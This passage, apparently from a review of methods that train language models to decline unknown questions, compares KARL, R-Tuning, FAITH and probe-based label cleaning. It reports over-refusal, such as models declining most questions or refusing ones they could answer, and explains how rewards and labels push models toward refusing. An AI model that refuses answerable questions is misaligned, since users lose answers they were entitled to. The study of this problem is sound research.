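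KARL applies the lenient rule to the model as it is at that point in training, so a question counts as known if at least one of the eight responses is correct. In that case, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns −1. If none of the eight is correct, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

The reward gives a different effective threshold from fine-tuning on the lenient rule, however. Suppose an attempt is right with probability $p$ and the other seven responses are all attempts. The average reward is

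$$2p-1\ \text{ for answering and }\ 2(1-p)^7-1\ \text{ for declining}$$

These are equal when $p$ is about 0.20, ignoring the rescaling of rewards within each group. If some of the seven are refusals, a right answer is less likely, so refusing is also the better choice at some success rates above that. This reward could therefore also push a model towards refusing. To prevent that, KARL begins with a stage that rewards only right answers on half of the questions.

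The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on new questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the answer to unknown questions | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 |
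| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL gave more right answers than the prompted model and far fewer wrong ones. Compared with the model rewarded only for right answers, a tougher baseline, its share of right answers was 13.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 27 points lower, so it lost about one right answer for every two wrong answers it avoided.

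Gao and colleagues also varied the number of responses, which shows how sampling errors affect training. With four responses instead of eight, the share of right answers fell from 42.7 to 32.2 per cent and refusals rose to 56.8 per cent. A model that answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of getting it wrong four times in a row, but only a 17 per cent chance of getting it wrong eight times in a row. Sixteen responses gave no improvement over eight.

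In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use sampled labels in reinforcement learning, but they set the labels before it starts and don't update them. They add a bonus to the reward for questions the model sometimes gets right and subtract a penalty for questions it never gets right. By their formula, the adjustment for a given question is the same whatever the model replies, so it can't by itself teach the model to decline to answer.

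### How errors in the labels carry over

Random labeling errors do limited damage if most similar questions have the right label, because the model learns the majority response. They matter more near the boundary, where the two labels are about equally common. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute many of these errors to lucky guesses and badly formatted answers. They trained a probe to separate known from unknown questions, then fine-tuned the model on only the quarter of questions that the probe classified most confidently.

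For Llama 3 8B, this raised a combined score for answering and declining on TriviaQA from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1. Using the probe's labels without dropping any questions gave 75.7, so both steps helped a little. Because the probe learned from labels based on correct answers, the method can remove random errors but not a grader's consistent mistakes.

Dropping all doubtful questions may also make a model recall less, even if it gives a cleaner boundary. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 16 to 5 per cent. MaybeKnown questions were the best training material for PaLM 2.

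Labels can also be accurate without measuring what a model knows. The Trust-Align models learned to decline whenever the documents supplied with a question don't contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested them on a benchmark that also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. The larger model attempted only 42.7 per cent of the answerable questions, and its refusals had little to do with what it could answer. Before this training, it had correctly answered 52.4 per cent of the answerable questions it later declined, not much below its 57.9 per cent on all answerable questions.

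Recall failures cause a similar problem. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but names the wrong band in all ten of its answers. The question is labeled "unknown", so the model is trained to answer "I don't know". That refusal is better than a wrong answer for a user who asks that exact question, but the training may have blocked a right answer for a user who would have rephrased it or turned on reasoning. The refusal would still count as prudent in the honesty score.

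Finally, training can change which questions a model knows the answers to while the labels stay the same. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions it already answered well. The probability of the right answer rose for 69 per cent of the questions where it had been below one half. Some of these increases may have been tiny, so the figure doesn't mean that 69 per cent of the unknown questions became known. But it shows that training on familiar material can improve a model's chances of correctly answering questions already labelled "I don't know".

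They first run this short round of training, see which questions the model then answers better, and leave those out of the unknown examples when they train the original model. This trial can only approximate the real training, which also teaches the model to decline, so the developer still has to test the finished model for questions it now refuses but could answer.
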